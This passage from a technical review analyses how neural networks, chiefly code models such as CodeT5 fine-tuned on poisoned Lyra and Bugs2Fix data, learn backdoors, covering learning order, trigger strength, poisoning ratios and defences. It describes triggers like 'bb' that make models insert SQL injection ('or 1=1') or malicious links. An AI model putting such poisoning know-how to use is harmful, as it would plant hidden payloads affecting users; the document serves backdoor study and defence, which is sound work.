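| 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.00009999 | 0.9999 |

The gradient on a token's raw score never exceeds 1 in size, however improbable the token is. The second factor in Yang and colleagues' formula contains p(1 − p), which cancels the explosion. The gradient on the parameters can still be large if they strongly affect the raw scores, but not because p is small.

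Measuring a token's influence by 1/p, which has no upper bound, would also predict the wrong order. Suppose the model starts by giving each clean token a probability of 0.5 and each poisoned token 0.01. The 80 poisoned tokens would then have a total influence of 8,000, and the 1,520 clean tokens 3,040. The poisoned tokens would dominate from the first step, and the model should learn the backdoor at once. With residuals (1 − p), the totals are about 79 for the poisoned tokens and 760 for the clean ones, which fits the clean pattern being learned first.

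Researchers studying wrongly labelled images made the same correction earlier. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, argued that cross-entropy implicitly gives more weight to difficult samples, which helps with clean data but can cause overfitting to wrong labels. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019), in *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, objected that comparisons of how much weight samples receive should use the gradient on the raw scores, and derived the residual as shown here. They also tested mean absolute error, a loss whose gradient on the raw scores is proportional to p(1 − p) and so approaches zero for very improbable labels. With 40% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, a network trained with cross-entropy fitted 75.0% of the wrong labels and 96.2% of the correct ones, while one trained with mean absolute error fitted 8.1%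 of the wrong labels and 74.3% of the correct ones.

Part of Yang and colleagues' idea still holds after the correction. Cross-entropy keeps giving a full-sized signal to any token the model has not fitted, while the signal from fitted tokens fades, so poisoned samples gain relative influence as the model fits the others. A poisoned token at a probability of 0.01 has about 50 times the residual (1 − p) of a clean token at 0.98. In *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the gradients of a family of fine-tuning losses as this residual multiplied by a gate. For cross-entropy the gate is always 1, so the loss does not distinguish a token the model has yet to learn from one that is wrong.

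### A toy model of trigger strength (the author's illustration)

A model with two weights, one for a clean feature and one for a trigger feature, can show how a feature's rarity and strength trade off. A share f of the samples is poisoned. Each clean sample contains only the clean feature, with strength a, and each poisoned sample contains only the trigger, with strength b. Before training, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 on both kinds of sample.

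Each step of gradient descent increases the trigger's weight in proportion to f × b × the residual. The factor f appears because only that share of samples contains the trigger, and b appears because a weight's gradient is the residual times its input. The trigger's raw score is its weight times b, so it grows in proportion to f × b², while the clean score grows in proportion to (1 − f) × a². As long as the residuals are equal, the model learns the trigger faster only if b²/a² is greater than (1 − f)/f.

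At 5% poisoning, that threshold is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the trigger's squared strength must be more than 19 times that of the clean feature, which means the trigger must be more than about 4.4 times as strong. At 1%, the threshold is 99, so the trigger must be more than about 10 times as strong. The table gives the time, in arbitrary units, that the toy model needs to raise the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.9.

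| Feature | Squared strength | Time at 5% poisoning | Time at 1% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| Trigger | 1 | 204 | 1,020 |
| Trigger | 10 | 20 | 102 |
| Trigger | 19 | 10.7 | 54 |
| Trigger | 99 | 2.1 | 10.3 |

So the model can learn either pattern first, and poisoning alone doesn't make a pattern come later. A trigger with a squared strength of 40 would be learned before the clean pattern at 5% poisoning and after it at 1%. Strength here stands for how clearly and consistently a feature shows up in the network's internal representation of the input, and a fixed stray word could well be strong in this sense.

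Clean skill also consists of many smaller rules. For a database function, these include how to fetch only the first row and when to close a connection. If the clean task on Lyra consisted of 50 equally frequent rules, with only one in each sample, each rule would occur in about 30 samples, fewer than the 80 that contain the trigger. A model could then learn the common parts of the task first, the backdoor next and the rarer clean rules last. Comparing the backdoor with a single score for clean skill would not show this order.

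A theoretical result on a related problem suggests that the poisoned pattern could instead be learned first. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses spurious features, which correlate with the right answer in the training data without determining it, such as the background in pictures of an animal. It proves that, under its assumptions, gradient descent learns the spurious feature very quickly and hardly learns the core one. A trigger is also easy to detect, but it is much rarer than spurious features usually are.

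The toy model's exact thresholds shouldn't be applied to real networks. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) solved a network with one hidden layer, in which all samples of a class are identical. They found that learning speed is roughly proportional to a class's share of the data multiplied by its input's strength, not its squared strength. Under that rule, a trigger at 5% poisoning would have to be 19 times as strong as the clean pattern to be learned as fast. They also describe gradient starvation, in which frequent features prevent a network from learning rarer ones that are equally informative. This probably doesn't protect against a backdoor, because the ordinary words of a description don't predict "or 1=1", so the model can't fit the payload without the trigger.

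The clean pattern's advantage also depends on the optimiser. Yang and colleagues trained with AdamW, which takes smaller steps for weights whose recent gradients have been large and larger steps for those whose gradients have been small. If the clean and poisoned tasks use separate weights, this makes up for much of the trigger's rarity. In the toy model with equal strengths and batches of 12, it would cut the clean feature's initial advantage from a factor of 19 to about 1.6 at 5% poisoning, and from 99 to about 3 at 1%. Where the two tasks share a weight, AdamW scales both contributions alike and the original factors remain. A real network shares many of its weights between tasks, so the true advantage is probably in between.

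Finally, the toy model leaves out the ordinary words that make up most of a poisoned description, and these still favour closing the query. The difference between two tokens' raw scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the model has learned only that 5% of queries continue with "or" and the rest close, the quotation mark's score is higher by ln 19, about 2.9. At 1%, the gap is ln 99, about 4.6. The trigger has to overcome this gap before the payload appears, so rarer poison means a larger gap as well as a weaker training signal.

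### What pretraining already supplies

Before fine-tuning, a code model already knows Python syntax and has probably seen many database queries, but it has had no reason to connect "bb" with "or 1=1". This gives the clean task a head start that the examples so far leave out.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, propose measuring this head start by the average probability that a model gives to the tokens of the fine-tuning data before fine-tuning. On mathematics, it was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised mathematics model, and 0.76 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model trained on a large amount of mathematics. It was about 0.50 on medical reasoning and about 0.01 on puzzles made of letters drawn with text characters, which had hardly appeared in the models' training data. They did not measure it for Lyra or for Yang and colleagues' models, but for a model trained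 on code, the probability for a database function would surely be closer to the mathematics figures than to the puzzle figure.

If the average is 0.8, the average clean residual is only 0.2 at the start. For the decisive tokens on Lyra, that would make the clean total 304 and the poisoned total 79, a ratio of about 4 to 1, compared with 19 to 1 when the residuals are equal. Pretraining would therefore make the model good at the clean task from the first step but shorten the period in which clean samples dominate the gradient. The real ratio on Lyra is probably higher than 4 to 1, because the decisive tokens are harder to predict than the average token.

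Pretraining may have supplied most of the clean skill, which would fit the flat BLEU curve on Lyra. If so, the order of learning reveals little about whether the clean task or the backdoor is easier to learn during fine-tuning. Tänzer and colleagues saw the plateau in BERT but not in the same network without pretraining, which suggests that pretraining can also delay the memorisation of random errors. Their result doesn't show whether it delays the learning of a consistent trigger in the same way.

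### Ordinary code in a poisoned output

In code generation, an attacker changes only a small part of a long target, whereas relabeling an image of a frog as a truck makes the whole target wrong. The average reference program in Lyra has about 58 tokens, and "or 1=1" adds about four, so more than nine tenths of a poisoned output is the same code the model would have learned from a clean sample. In Bugs2Fix, the average corrected snippet has about 152 tokens, and an infinite loop adds only a few.

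The poisoned samples therefore train the clean task as well. For most of the ordinary code in Lyra, the model effectively has 1,600 training samples. They split into 1,520 clean and 80 poisoned samples only where the payload goes. If the 58 ordinary tokens in a poisoned program start with an average residual of 0.2, their residuals add up to about 12, while those of the payload's four tokens can't add up to more than 4. So in the early steps, even a poisoned sample mostly trains the model to write better database functions.

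Only the first token of the payload, "or", competes with the clean task. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, so "or" is already in the context when the model predicts "1=1". The later tokens don't conflict with any clean sample, because clean queries don't have "or" at that point. Assuming one decisive token per sample is therefore a reasonable simplification.

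The overlap explains why a backdoor needn't lower BLEU, and it helps the model learn the clean task slightly sooner. This direct effect can't explain much of the delay, since the 80 extra samples add only about 5% to the clean data. The indirect effect may be larger. Ordinary tokens dominate the updates to the parameters that all tokens share, so the few payload tokens have less influence on those parameters.

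### What the experiments on code models test

The training curves for Lyra and Bugs2Fix show when the scores change, so they can show whether the clean pattern is learned first, but not why. Yang and colleagues report no gradients, residuals or losses for individual tokens. In their experiment most relevant to the cause, they replace cross-entropy with other losses and check whether the backdoor still forms.

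One of these is generalised cross-entropy, Zhang and Sabuncu's loss. Its gate is p raised to a power between 0 and 1, so it weakens the signal from improbable tokens. If the power is one half, a token with a probability of 0.01 gives a signal of about 0.1 instead of 0.99. On Lyra, with the stray word inserted three times, ASR stayed at about zero throughout training with this loss and with DeCE, Yang and colleagues' own loss, which also limits that signal. ASR rose to nearly 90% with cross-entropy.

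This is good evidence that the backdoor on Lyra depends on a strong signal from improbable tokens. It doesn't show whether that signal is bounded, because weakening it should hinder the backdoor under both the original argument and the corrected one. It also doesn't explain why the clean task was learned first. Damping the signal didn't always prevent the backdoor. On Bugs2Fix with an added statement as the trigger, CodeT5 trained with generalised cross-entropy still produced the payload for 91% of triggered inputs. On Lyra, generalised cross-entropy gave protection but reduced clean performance, with a BLEU of 58.7 compared with 70.6 for cross-entropy. Clean tokens to which the model assigns low probability lose their signal too, as happened with mean absolute error on images.

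The fading of clean residuals is thus well supported for images but only plausible for code models. Researchers could test it by recording the loss on the decisive clean tokens and on "or" at each checkpoint, converting each loss to a residual, and adding up the clean and poisoned residuals separately. The residual of the correct token is 1 − exp(−loss), so a loss of 4.6 means a residual of 0.99 and a loss of 0.02 means a residual of 0.02. If the backdoor forms only after the clean total drops below the poisoned total, the takeover is a good explanation. If it forms while the clean total is still several times larger, the model must be learning the trigger separately, at a pace set by the trigger's rarity and strength.

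The head start from pretraining and the token overlap are also only plausible causes of the delay, although the overlap itself is a fact about the data. Researchers could test the head start by fine-tuning the same network with and without its earlier training on code. They could test the overlap by excluding the ordinary tokens of the 80 poisoned programs from the loss, so that the model learns only the payload from those samples. If ASR still rises at the same step, the ordinary code in those samples contributes little to the delay.

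## When the poisoned pattern is learned first

Researchers usually find that image classifiers learn the poisoned pictures first, the reverse of the order on Lyra. The network fits them within an epoch or two and takes much longer to fit the clean ones. This is called the quick learning phenomenon, and several defences rely on it. Some papers report that language models also learn the poisoned pattern first. The toy model of trigger strength allows either order, so the useful question is which conditions produce each one.

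### Nine attacks on an image classifier

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trained a WideResNet image classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the 50,000 training pictures poisoned and a learning rate of 0.1. They left out data augmentation (random cropping and flipping) because it weakens backdoors. They repeated the run with nine attacks. BadNets, the simplest, stamps a small fixed pattern on each poisoned picture and changes its label to the attacker's class. Blend mixes a fixed pattern into the whole picture. A few attacks leave the labels unchanged and poison only pictures already in the attacker's class. One of these, SIG, overlays a wave-like signal.

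In all nine runs, the average loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones. For six attacks, the poisoned loss was almost zero after two epochs. SIG and two attacks built around the network's internal features took longer. Both losses are cross-entropy, so this comparison avoids the mismatch between BLEU and ASR that complicates the Lyra results.

A small part of the drop in loss on poisoned pictures can happen without the network learning the trigger. When the attacker relabels 5,000 pictures, about a fifth of all training pictures have the same label. A network that ignored the pictures and learned only how often each label occurs would have a loss of about 1.6 on poisoned pictures and 2.3 on clean ones. Learning label frequencies alone could not bring the loss close to zero, so the networks must have learned the trigger very early.

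They also saw poisoned pictures 10,000 times in two epochs, whereas the models on Lyra reached an ASR of nearly 90% after seeing poisoned samples about 240 times. The loss may have dropped well before the two epochs ended, and the networks are too different for a precise comparison. Still, nothing here suggests that image classifiers need fewer poisoned examples than code models do. The larger difference is probably in the clean task. A WideResNet with random weights has to learn to tell frogs from trucks from scratch, while CodeT5 could already write code before fine-tuning.

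Li and colleagues attribute the backdoor being learned first to its being the easier task. A clean dataset always contains some hard pictures, but a backdoor adds one simple link between a trigger and a class. They argue that attackers can't avoid making the trigger easy to learn, because a hard one would fail or need far more poisoned samples. This explains why triggers tend to be easy, but whether they are easier than the clean task depends on what the network can already do.

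Their defence gives a second check on which pattern is learned first, since it works only if the poisoned pictures have the lowest loss. For the first 20 epochs, it reverses the training signal for any picture whose loss falls below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.61 for the given label. This keeps the loss on clean pictures near the threshold, but the network fits poisoned ones so quickly that their loss falls below it anyway. The defender then sets aside the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, trains normally for 60 epochs, and spends the last 20 raising the loss on those pictures so that the network unlearns the trigger.

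Against BadNets, all 500 pictures set aside in this way carried the trigger, and the final ASR fell from 100% to 3%. Without the threshold, only 26% of the 500 carried it, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. An ordinary network clearly learns the poisoned pattern first, but by epoch 20 it has fitted so many clean pictures that a low loss no longer identifies the poisoned ones.

### BadNets with and without augmentation

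The same paper mentions a conflicting result from Shen and Sanghavi (2019), who found that networks were more accurate on clean samples early in training. Li and colleagues point out that those experiments covered only simple BadNets attacks. That hardly explains the conflict, because BadNets was one of the nine attacks in their own study and the network learned it quickly.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later found the same exception. It compared the loss on poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 pictures for three attacks at a range of poisoning ratios, using a different network, PreAct-ResNet18. For Blended (which Li and colleagues call Blend) and SIG, the poisoned loss usually fell much faster than the clean loss, and a higher ratio or a stronger trigger made it fall faster still. For BadNets, the poisoned loss fell more slowly than the clean loss, although the finished network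 had a high ASR.

The researchers suspect that the BadNets patch is too small to survive augmentation, which can crop it out or move it. This would explain why Li and colleagues, who trained without augmentation, saw the opposite result. But the two studies also used different networks, and neither tested BadNets with and without augmentation while keeping everything else fixed. Together, the studies show that the same attack on the same dataset can produce either order.

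*BackdoorBench* also directly measures how far the gradients from different samples agree, which the label-noise literature only describes. For each parameter, the researchers took the gradient from every sample in a group, squared the mean and divided it by the variance. If the gradients average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio is 4. If they average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.01, because most of the gradients cancel out. The researchers averaged this ratio over all parameters, separately for poisoned and clean pictures.

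Under the Blended attack, the ratio was much higher for poisoned pictures than for clean ones at every poisoning ratio and trigger strength, especially in the early epochs. Poisoned pictures also had larger gradients. This supports the idea that poisoned samples reinforce each other, whereas random errors cancel out. But the clean pictures belong to ten classes and the poisoned ones all share one target class, so part of the difference would appear even without a trigger. A fairer comparison would use clean pictures from a single class.

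Gradient agreement also can't compensate when poisoned samples are too rare. At a poisoning ratio of 0.1%, CIFAR-10 contains 50 poisoned images. Their gradients were still large and agreed with each other, but the researchers conclude that so few samples could not dominate the updates.

The study's third measurement is how often the network forgets a training picture, meaning that its prediction matches the picture's label in one epoch but not in the next. The network forgot poisoned pictures more often than clean ones when there were few of them or the trigger was faint, and less often when there were enough of them and the trigger was strong enough. A backdoor can be unstable early in training even when the loss on poisoned pictures is falling quickly.

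*BackdoorBench* also tested the defence of Li and colleagues against an attack that leaves labels unchanged. At 10% poisoning, all 500 pictures that the defence set aside carried the trigger. At 5%, none did. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class and this attack poisons only one class, so at 10% every picture in that class carries the trigger, while at 5% half of them are still clean. But Li and colleagues report that their defence reduced the ASR of the same attack from 54% to zero at only 1% poisoning, which suggests that the network did fit the poisoned pictures early. The training set-up may again explain the conflict.

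### Two stages in RoBERTa

The clearest case outside code of a model learning the clean pattern first comes from Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*. They trained RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on general text, to classify film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. The triggers were the meaningless words "cf", "mn", "bb" and "tq". They measured clean accuracy and ASR at fixed intervals throughout training.

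Accuracy rose first, then ASR, and both ended high. Zhu and colleagues call the first stage moderate fitting and the second overfitting. This curve includes the rise in both scores, whereas the Lyra measurements miss the rise in BLEU, which was already flat at the first measurement.

However, the curve comes from a restricted form of fine-tuning. RoBERTa's own weights stayed fixed, and training changed only a small set of added weights, all generated from a bottleneck of 256 numbers. This restriction could itself have delayed the backdoor, since a narrower bottleneck suppressed it.

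The researchers also examined the model's internal features at an early and a late checkpoint in this run. They used three groups of sentences: negative sentences, copies of those with a trigger inserted, and positive sentences. They plotted the groups with t-SNE, a method that places samples with similar features close together on a plane. At the early checkpoint, the positive and negative sentences were separate, and the triggered sentences almost completely overlapped with the negative ones. At the late checkpoint, the triggered sentences had moved away and formed four clusters, one for each trigger word.

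This is stronger evidence than the plots of CodeT5's hidden states because it includes a checkpoint from before the backdoor had formed. At that checkpoint, the model classified a sentence by its sentiment whether or not it contained "bb". The overlap doesn't prove that the trigger had no effect on the features, since t-SNE can hide small differences. The four late clusters indicate that the model still represented the four words separately after it had linked them all to the same label, so in this run it may have learned four backdoors, each from about a quarter of the poisoned samples.

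Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the delay is related to backdoors. They mixed all 6,920 training sentences of SST-2 with 464 articles from AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted into four topics. The articles made up about 6% of the mixture and had no triggers or false labels. The table gives the models' accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Setting | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 94.95% | 92.79% |
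| 1 epoch | 93.68% | 83.92% |
| Learning rate 5e-6 | 94.23% | 93.05% |
| Learning rate 1e-6 | 93.41% | 78.82% |
| Learning rate 5e-7 | 91.93% | 69.13% |

Less training hurt the rare task far more than the common one. This resembles the harmless control proposed for Lyra and suggests that rarity alone can produce a delay. But the delay is smaller than it appears from the raw scores. Guessing would score about 50% on SST-2 and 25% on AG News. After one epoch, when the model had seen each news article once, it had made about 97% of its ten-epoch improvement over guessing on SST-2 and about 87% on AG News.

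These scores also come from separate finished models, so they don't show the order of learning within one run. Sorting news may also be harder to learn than judging sentiment. Training on the reverse mixture, with 6,920 news articles and 464 film reviews, would separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of rarity.

### A pretrained image model

Zhu and colleagues say their result differs from that of Li and colleagues because the WideResNet had no pretraining and a high learning rate. A pretrained network can already extract ordinary features, so it may learn the clean task more easily.

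They tested this by fine-tuning VGG16, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, on poisoned CIFAR-10. With a learning rate of 5e-4 and a small patch as the trigger, clean accuracy was high and the attack success rate (ASR) was low for the first few epochs. So an image classifier can learn clean patterns before poisoned ones on the same dataset that Li and colleagues used.

The experiment doesn't show that pretraining is the cause, because VGG16 also differs from the WideResNet in architecture and learning rate. The right comparison would be a VGG16 without pretraining, trained at the same learning rate. Zhu and colleagues also examine pretraining in a language model in an appendix, but they base their answer to Li and colleagues on the image experiment. Tänzer and colleagues did change pretraining alone, but only for random label errors.

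The effect of the learning rate is easier to judge, because Zhu and colleagues trained the same pretrained VGG16 at both 1e-2 and 5e-4. They describe a clean-first phase only at the lower rate. But lowering the rate may not change the order in which the network learns the patterns. If steps are small, a network trained at one-twentieth of the rate mostly just needs 20 times as many steps to reach the same point. Five epochs at 5e-4 would then correspond to a quarter of an epoch at 1e-2. The researchers measured only once per epoch, so the same clean-first phase could have ended before the first measurement at the higher rate.

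A high learning rate speeds up training, but its large steps may also destroy features that the network gained from pretraining, and the clean task would then lose its head start. Plotting scores from within the first epoch at both rates against learning rate times steps would help distinguish the two explanations. If the curves coincide, the learning rate only changes how long the early phase lasts.

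This reasoning doesn't apply to the result of Li and colleagues, because their networks can't have mastered the clean task first. After two epochs, the networks' loss was almost zero on most kinds of poisoned pictures but still well above that on clean ones.

The blended trigger is harder to reconcile with the explanation from pretraining. With the same pretrained VGG16, neither the low learning rate nor stopping after five epochs prevented the model from learning this backdoor. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that blending changes the whole image, while a patch changes only one part. They suspect something similar happens in text, where triggers that change a sentence's grammatical structure were hard to suppress on AG News. Pretraining and a low learning rate therefore aren't enough to produce a useful clean-first phase unless the trigger is also weak enough.

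### Poison-first results in language models

Other researchers report the opposite order in models and data very similar to those of Zhu and colleagues. Gu and colleagues (2023) observed that a language model's loss converges faster on a backdoor than on the clean task. To explain this, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, using the same four trigger words in one run and the sentence "I watch this 3D movie" in another.

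They explain this by the frequency of the function that a network computes. A function has a low frequency if its output changes slowly as the input changes, and a high frequency if its output switches back and forth between similar inputs. The rule that any sentence with the trigger is positive gives the same answer for very different sentences, so it has a low frequency. Classifying sentiment involves higher frequencies, because one small word can reverse the meaning of a review. Networks tend to fit low frequencies first, which is known as the frequency principle.

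To test this, the researchers split the model's outputs into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part and compared each with the same part of the correct answers. The high-frequency share of the backdoor was typically about a hundred times smaller than that of the clean task. In the low-frequency part, the error on triggered sentences fluctuated at first, then dropped quickly to a small value, while the error on clean sentences fell gradually. The researchers conclude that the backdoor converges significantly faster than the clean task.

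This finding and the two stages in RoBERTa could both be true of one run, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose that, at step 300, a model classifies 90% of clean sentences correctly and typically gives the right label a probability of 0.8, while the trigger still has no effect. By step 500, the model gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.99 on every triggered sentence, and its typical probability for the right label on clean sentences has risen to 0.9. The model learned the clean task first if judged by accuracy and ASR, but it learned the backdoor first if judged by which error gets close to zero first.

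The fluctuation at the start of the backdoor's curve would fit such a late but steep drop. This could reconcile the studies, but their results may also differ because they used different models and trained different numbers of weights. For a defender, whether the model becomes accurate before the backdoor works matters more than which loss finishes falling first. A model that is already 90% accurate and has no working backdoor is worth keeping, even if further training would push the backdoor's loss below the clean task's.

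Wu, Zhang and colleagues also tried to change the learning order by rescaling part of the network so that higher-frequency functions became easier to fit. They added this to a form of fine-tuning that trains only a few extra weights. With word triggers on SST-2, the clean task converged sooner and the backdoor more slowly, and the final ASR fell from 66% to 43%. With a trigger sentence on AG News, rescaling changed almost nothing, and the ASR stayed at about 100%. Their full defence, which also steers the updates with a small set of trusted clean samples, reduced it to 4%. Frequency may well be part of the reason that triggers are easy to learn, but this intervention only partly supports that idea.

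In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found that a backdoor can be learned quickly from the output of a network's early layers. They froze RoBERTa, poisoned 5% of SST-2 with the trigger "bb", and trained small classifiers on the output of single layers. Within 300 steps, the classifiers on layers 1 and 4 had overfitted the poisoned sentences, while their loss on clean sentences was still much higher. At 32 sentences per batch, 300 steps include about 480 encounters with a poisoned sentence, the same order of magnitude as the 240 on Lyra.

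The classifier clearly learned the poisoned pattern first, but it used only the model's lower layers. These mainly represent words and phrases, so they show whether "bb" occurs but contain little information about sentiment. The full model also has upper layers, where pretraining has already produced features that help with meaning. Freezing and cutting the network removes these features, which would have helped with the clean task, but keeps the ones that help detect the trigger.

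Their honeypot defence exploits this gap. It attaches a small classifier to layer 1 to absorb the backdoor, and the main model's training ignores samples that the classifier fits much better than the main model does. In the finished models, ASR was below 10% with the honeypot on layers 0 to 3, and higher on layers 4 to 6. This suggests that the trigger's advantage shrinks as features become richer. A stray word in a description of a database function is just as easy to detect in the lowest layers of a code model, so difficulty detecting "bb" can't explain why the backdoor on Lyra was slow.

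Generalised cross-entropy kept the backdoor out on Lyra, but in the honeypot it made the classifier learn poisoned sentences faster and clean ones more slowly, which is why Tang and colleagues chose it. It weakens the signal from improbable answers, so it helps whichever pattern the model already assigns a higher probability. The payload on Lyra presumably started with a very low probability, whereas an untrained classifier with only two labels gives the attacker's label a probability of about 0.5. At that probability, a square-root gate keeps 71% of the signal, compared with 10% at 0.01.

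This suggests that a backdoor should take longer to become visible in a generating model than in a classifier, even if both learn to detect the trigger equally fast. A classifier already produces the attacker's label often, because it is one of a few ordinary answers. A generating model chooses among thousands of tokens, and the payload has to become more likely than the ones that normally appear in its place.

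There is little evidence from generation tasks that could test this. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and a question-answering dataset. In the poisoned samples, the correct answer was followed by an invitation to click a malicious link. They computed each training sample's gradient at the output layer and found that the gradients of poisoned and clean samples formed clearly separate groups.

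The paper cites the faster convergence of backdoors as its motivation, but it doesn't measure which of the two tasks the model learned first. The separate groups don't imply an order either. At the output layer, a sample's gradient is its residuals multiplied by the hidden states, so a sample whose target contains the link, unlike a clean sample, pushes up the scores of the link's tokens. This difference exists before the model has learned anything from the poisoned data.

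### Which conditions favour which order

The table lists the conditions that differ between the clean-first and poison-first results and shows whether a study has varied each one alone.

| Condition | Favours clean-first | Favours poison-first | Varied alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretrained model | Random starting weights | Only for random label errors, among the comparisons described here |
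| Learning rate | Low | High | Yes, by Zhu and colleagues in VGG16 |
| Trigger strength | Small or faint trigger | Trigger that changes the whole input | Yes, in *BackdoorBench*, and in VGG16 |
| Augmentation | Present, with a small patch | Absent | No |
| Type of task | Generation | Classification | No |

Trigger strength is the best-supported explanation for why a poisoned pattern is learned first. In *BackdoorBench*, the network learned the same trigger faster when it was made stronger at a fixed poisoning ratio, and the patch and the blended pattern behaved differently in the same pretrained VGG16. The learning rate also has an effect, but it may be one of duration. Pretraining is the most plausible reason for the contrast between Lyra and the image results, though the evidence for it is mostly indirect.

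Several of these conditions favoured clean-first learning in the code models on Lyra. The models were pretrained and generative, they used a learning rate of 5e-5, and the trigger in the recorded run was a stray word inserted three times. No experiment shows which of these conditions the clean-first order depends on. A code model that classifies programs as safe or vulnerable is not generative, so the Lyra curves are a poor guide to how it learns.

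Researchers could isolate the effect of task type with the data they already have. They would fine-tune two copies of CodeT5 at the same learning rate on the same Lyra descriptions, with "bb" in the same 80 of them. The first copy would learn to write the function, with "or 1=1" as the payload. The second would learn to answer with a single word whether the function returns one row or several, and the attacker would make the answer "several" whenever "bb" occurs. If the backdoor forms much earlier relative to the clean task in the second copy, the type of output accounts for part of the delay on Lyra.

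## How the poisoning ratio, dataset and trigger change the result

Researchers have varied the amount of poison, the dataset and the trigger far more often than they have tracked what a model learns during training. Most of their results are attack success rates (ASRs) measured after training, which show whether a model learned the backdoor but not when.

### More poison on Lyra and Pisces

Yang and colleagues trained their five models with three triggers and three poisoning ratios on each dataset. The table shows the final ASR for some of the runs on Lyra and on Pisces, its Java counterpart.

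| Model and dataset | Trigger | 1% poisoned | 2% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, Lyra | One stray word | 58% | 92% | 97% |
| CodeT5, Lyra | Three stray words | 85% | 95% | 99% |
| CodeT5, Lyra | Reworded description | 51% | 91% | 96% |
| CodeBERT, Lyra | One stray word | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| CodeBERT, Lyra | Three stray words | 16% | 5% | 57% |
| GraphCodeBERT, Pisces | Three stray words | 64% | 37% | 38% |

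ASR nearly always rises with the poisoning ratio. The published scores for all models, datasets and triggers, including Bugs2Fix, allow 90 comparisons between one ratio and the next higher one. ASR rises in 80 of them, stays the same in two and falls in eight, six times by less than two percentage points.

The table shows two large drops in ASR when the share of poison doubled, from 64% to 37% for GraphCodeBERT on Pisces and from 16% to 5% for CodeBERT on Lyra. GraphCodeBERT's drop is about 53 fewer successes among roughly 200 test inputs, far too many for the choice of inputs to explain.

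A better explanation is that GraphCodeBERT and CodeBERT had become worse at writing database functions in general, and a model that garbles the query is less likely to produce the payload intact. In the same runs, GraphCodeBERT's BLEU on clean inputs fell from 57.1 to 47.7 and CodeBERT's from 60.3 to 48.5. The extra poison probably didn't cause this drop, since CodeT5's BLEU barely changed on either dataset with the same trigger. CodeBERT's clean BLEU is lowest at a 2% poisoning ratio in five of its six series on Lyra and Pisces, and recovers at 5% in all five. This odd pattern suggests a common cause, perhaps the random seed of 42 used in every run.

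Each setting has only one run, so the effect of the ratio can't be separated from the effect of the seed. The seed probably also determines which descriptions receive the trigger, and at 1% on Lyra only 16 do. The upward trend is reliable because it appears in so many runs, but any single score in the table could plausibly change by ten points or more in a repeat.

### Samples, exposures and steps

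The poisoning ratio alone doesn't determine how many poisoned samples there are or how often the model trains on them. At 1%, Lyra has 16 poisoned samples, and the model trains on each one 20 times over 20 epochs, for 320 exposures. At 0.1%, Bugs2Fix has about 47 poisoned samples, and the model trains on each one twice, for about 94 exposures. Bugs2Fix therefore has about three times as many poisoned samples as Lyra at a tenth of the ratio, but less than a third as many exposures.

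Yang and colleagues conclude that a 1% poisoning ratio makes the trigger hard to learn on a small dataset but is enough on a large one. Much of this difference comes from the number of poisoned samples, since 1% of Bugs2Fix is 467 samples.

The next table gives these quantities for CodeT5. The last three rows come from Wang and colleagues' code summarisation experiments, which used ten epochs and a batch size of one by default. The trigger in these rows is the fixed line whose error message never prints.

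| Dataset and trigger | Ratio | Poisoned samples | Exposures | Final ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyra, one stray word | 1% | 16 | 320 | 58% |
| Lyra, one stray word | 5% | 80 | 1,600 | 97% |
| Bugs2Fix, function name | 0.1% | 47 | 94 | 0.04% |
| Bugs2Fix, dead code | 0.1% | 47 | 94 | 91% |
| Bugs2Fix, function name | 0.5% | 233 | 466 | 99% |
| Summaries, 10,000 samples | 0.08% | 8 | 80 | 51% |
| Summaries, 300,000 samples | 0.007% | 20 | 200 | 83% |
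| Summaries, 454,451 samples | 0.004% | 20 | 200 | 2% |

None of the three quantities predicts the result. One of the lowest ratios in the table has an ASR of 83%, and 94 exposures worked for one trigger but not for another. For a given dataset and trigger, more poison still raises the ASR, but a ratio from one study can't be applied to another.

For Lyra, the number of exposures to poisoned examples gives a rough prediction of when the backdoor appears. In the recorded run, which used three stray words as the trigger, ASR neared 90% after about 240 exposures, or three epochs at 5% poisoning. At 1%, a model needs 15 epochs to reach 240 exposures. If the timing depended only on exposures, the backdoor would appear around step 2,000 of a 2,680-step run, and the early phase would last for most of the training. CodeT5's final ASR of 85% in that setting is compatible with such a late rise, but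 also with a much earlier one. Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker who adds enough poison may eliminate the early phase, but they show no training curve for this.

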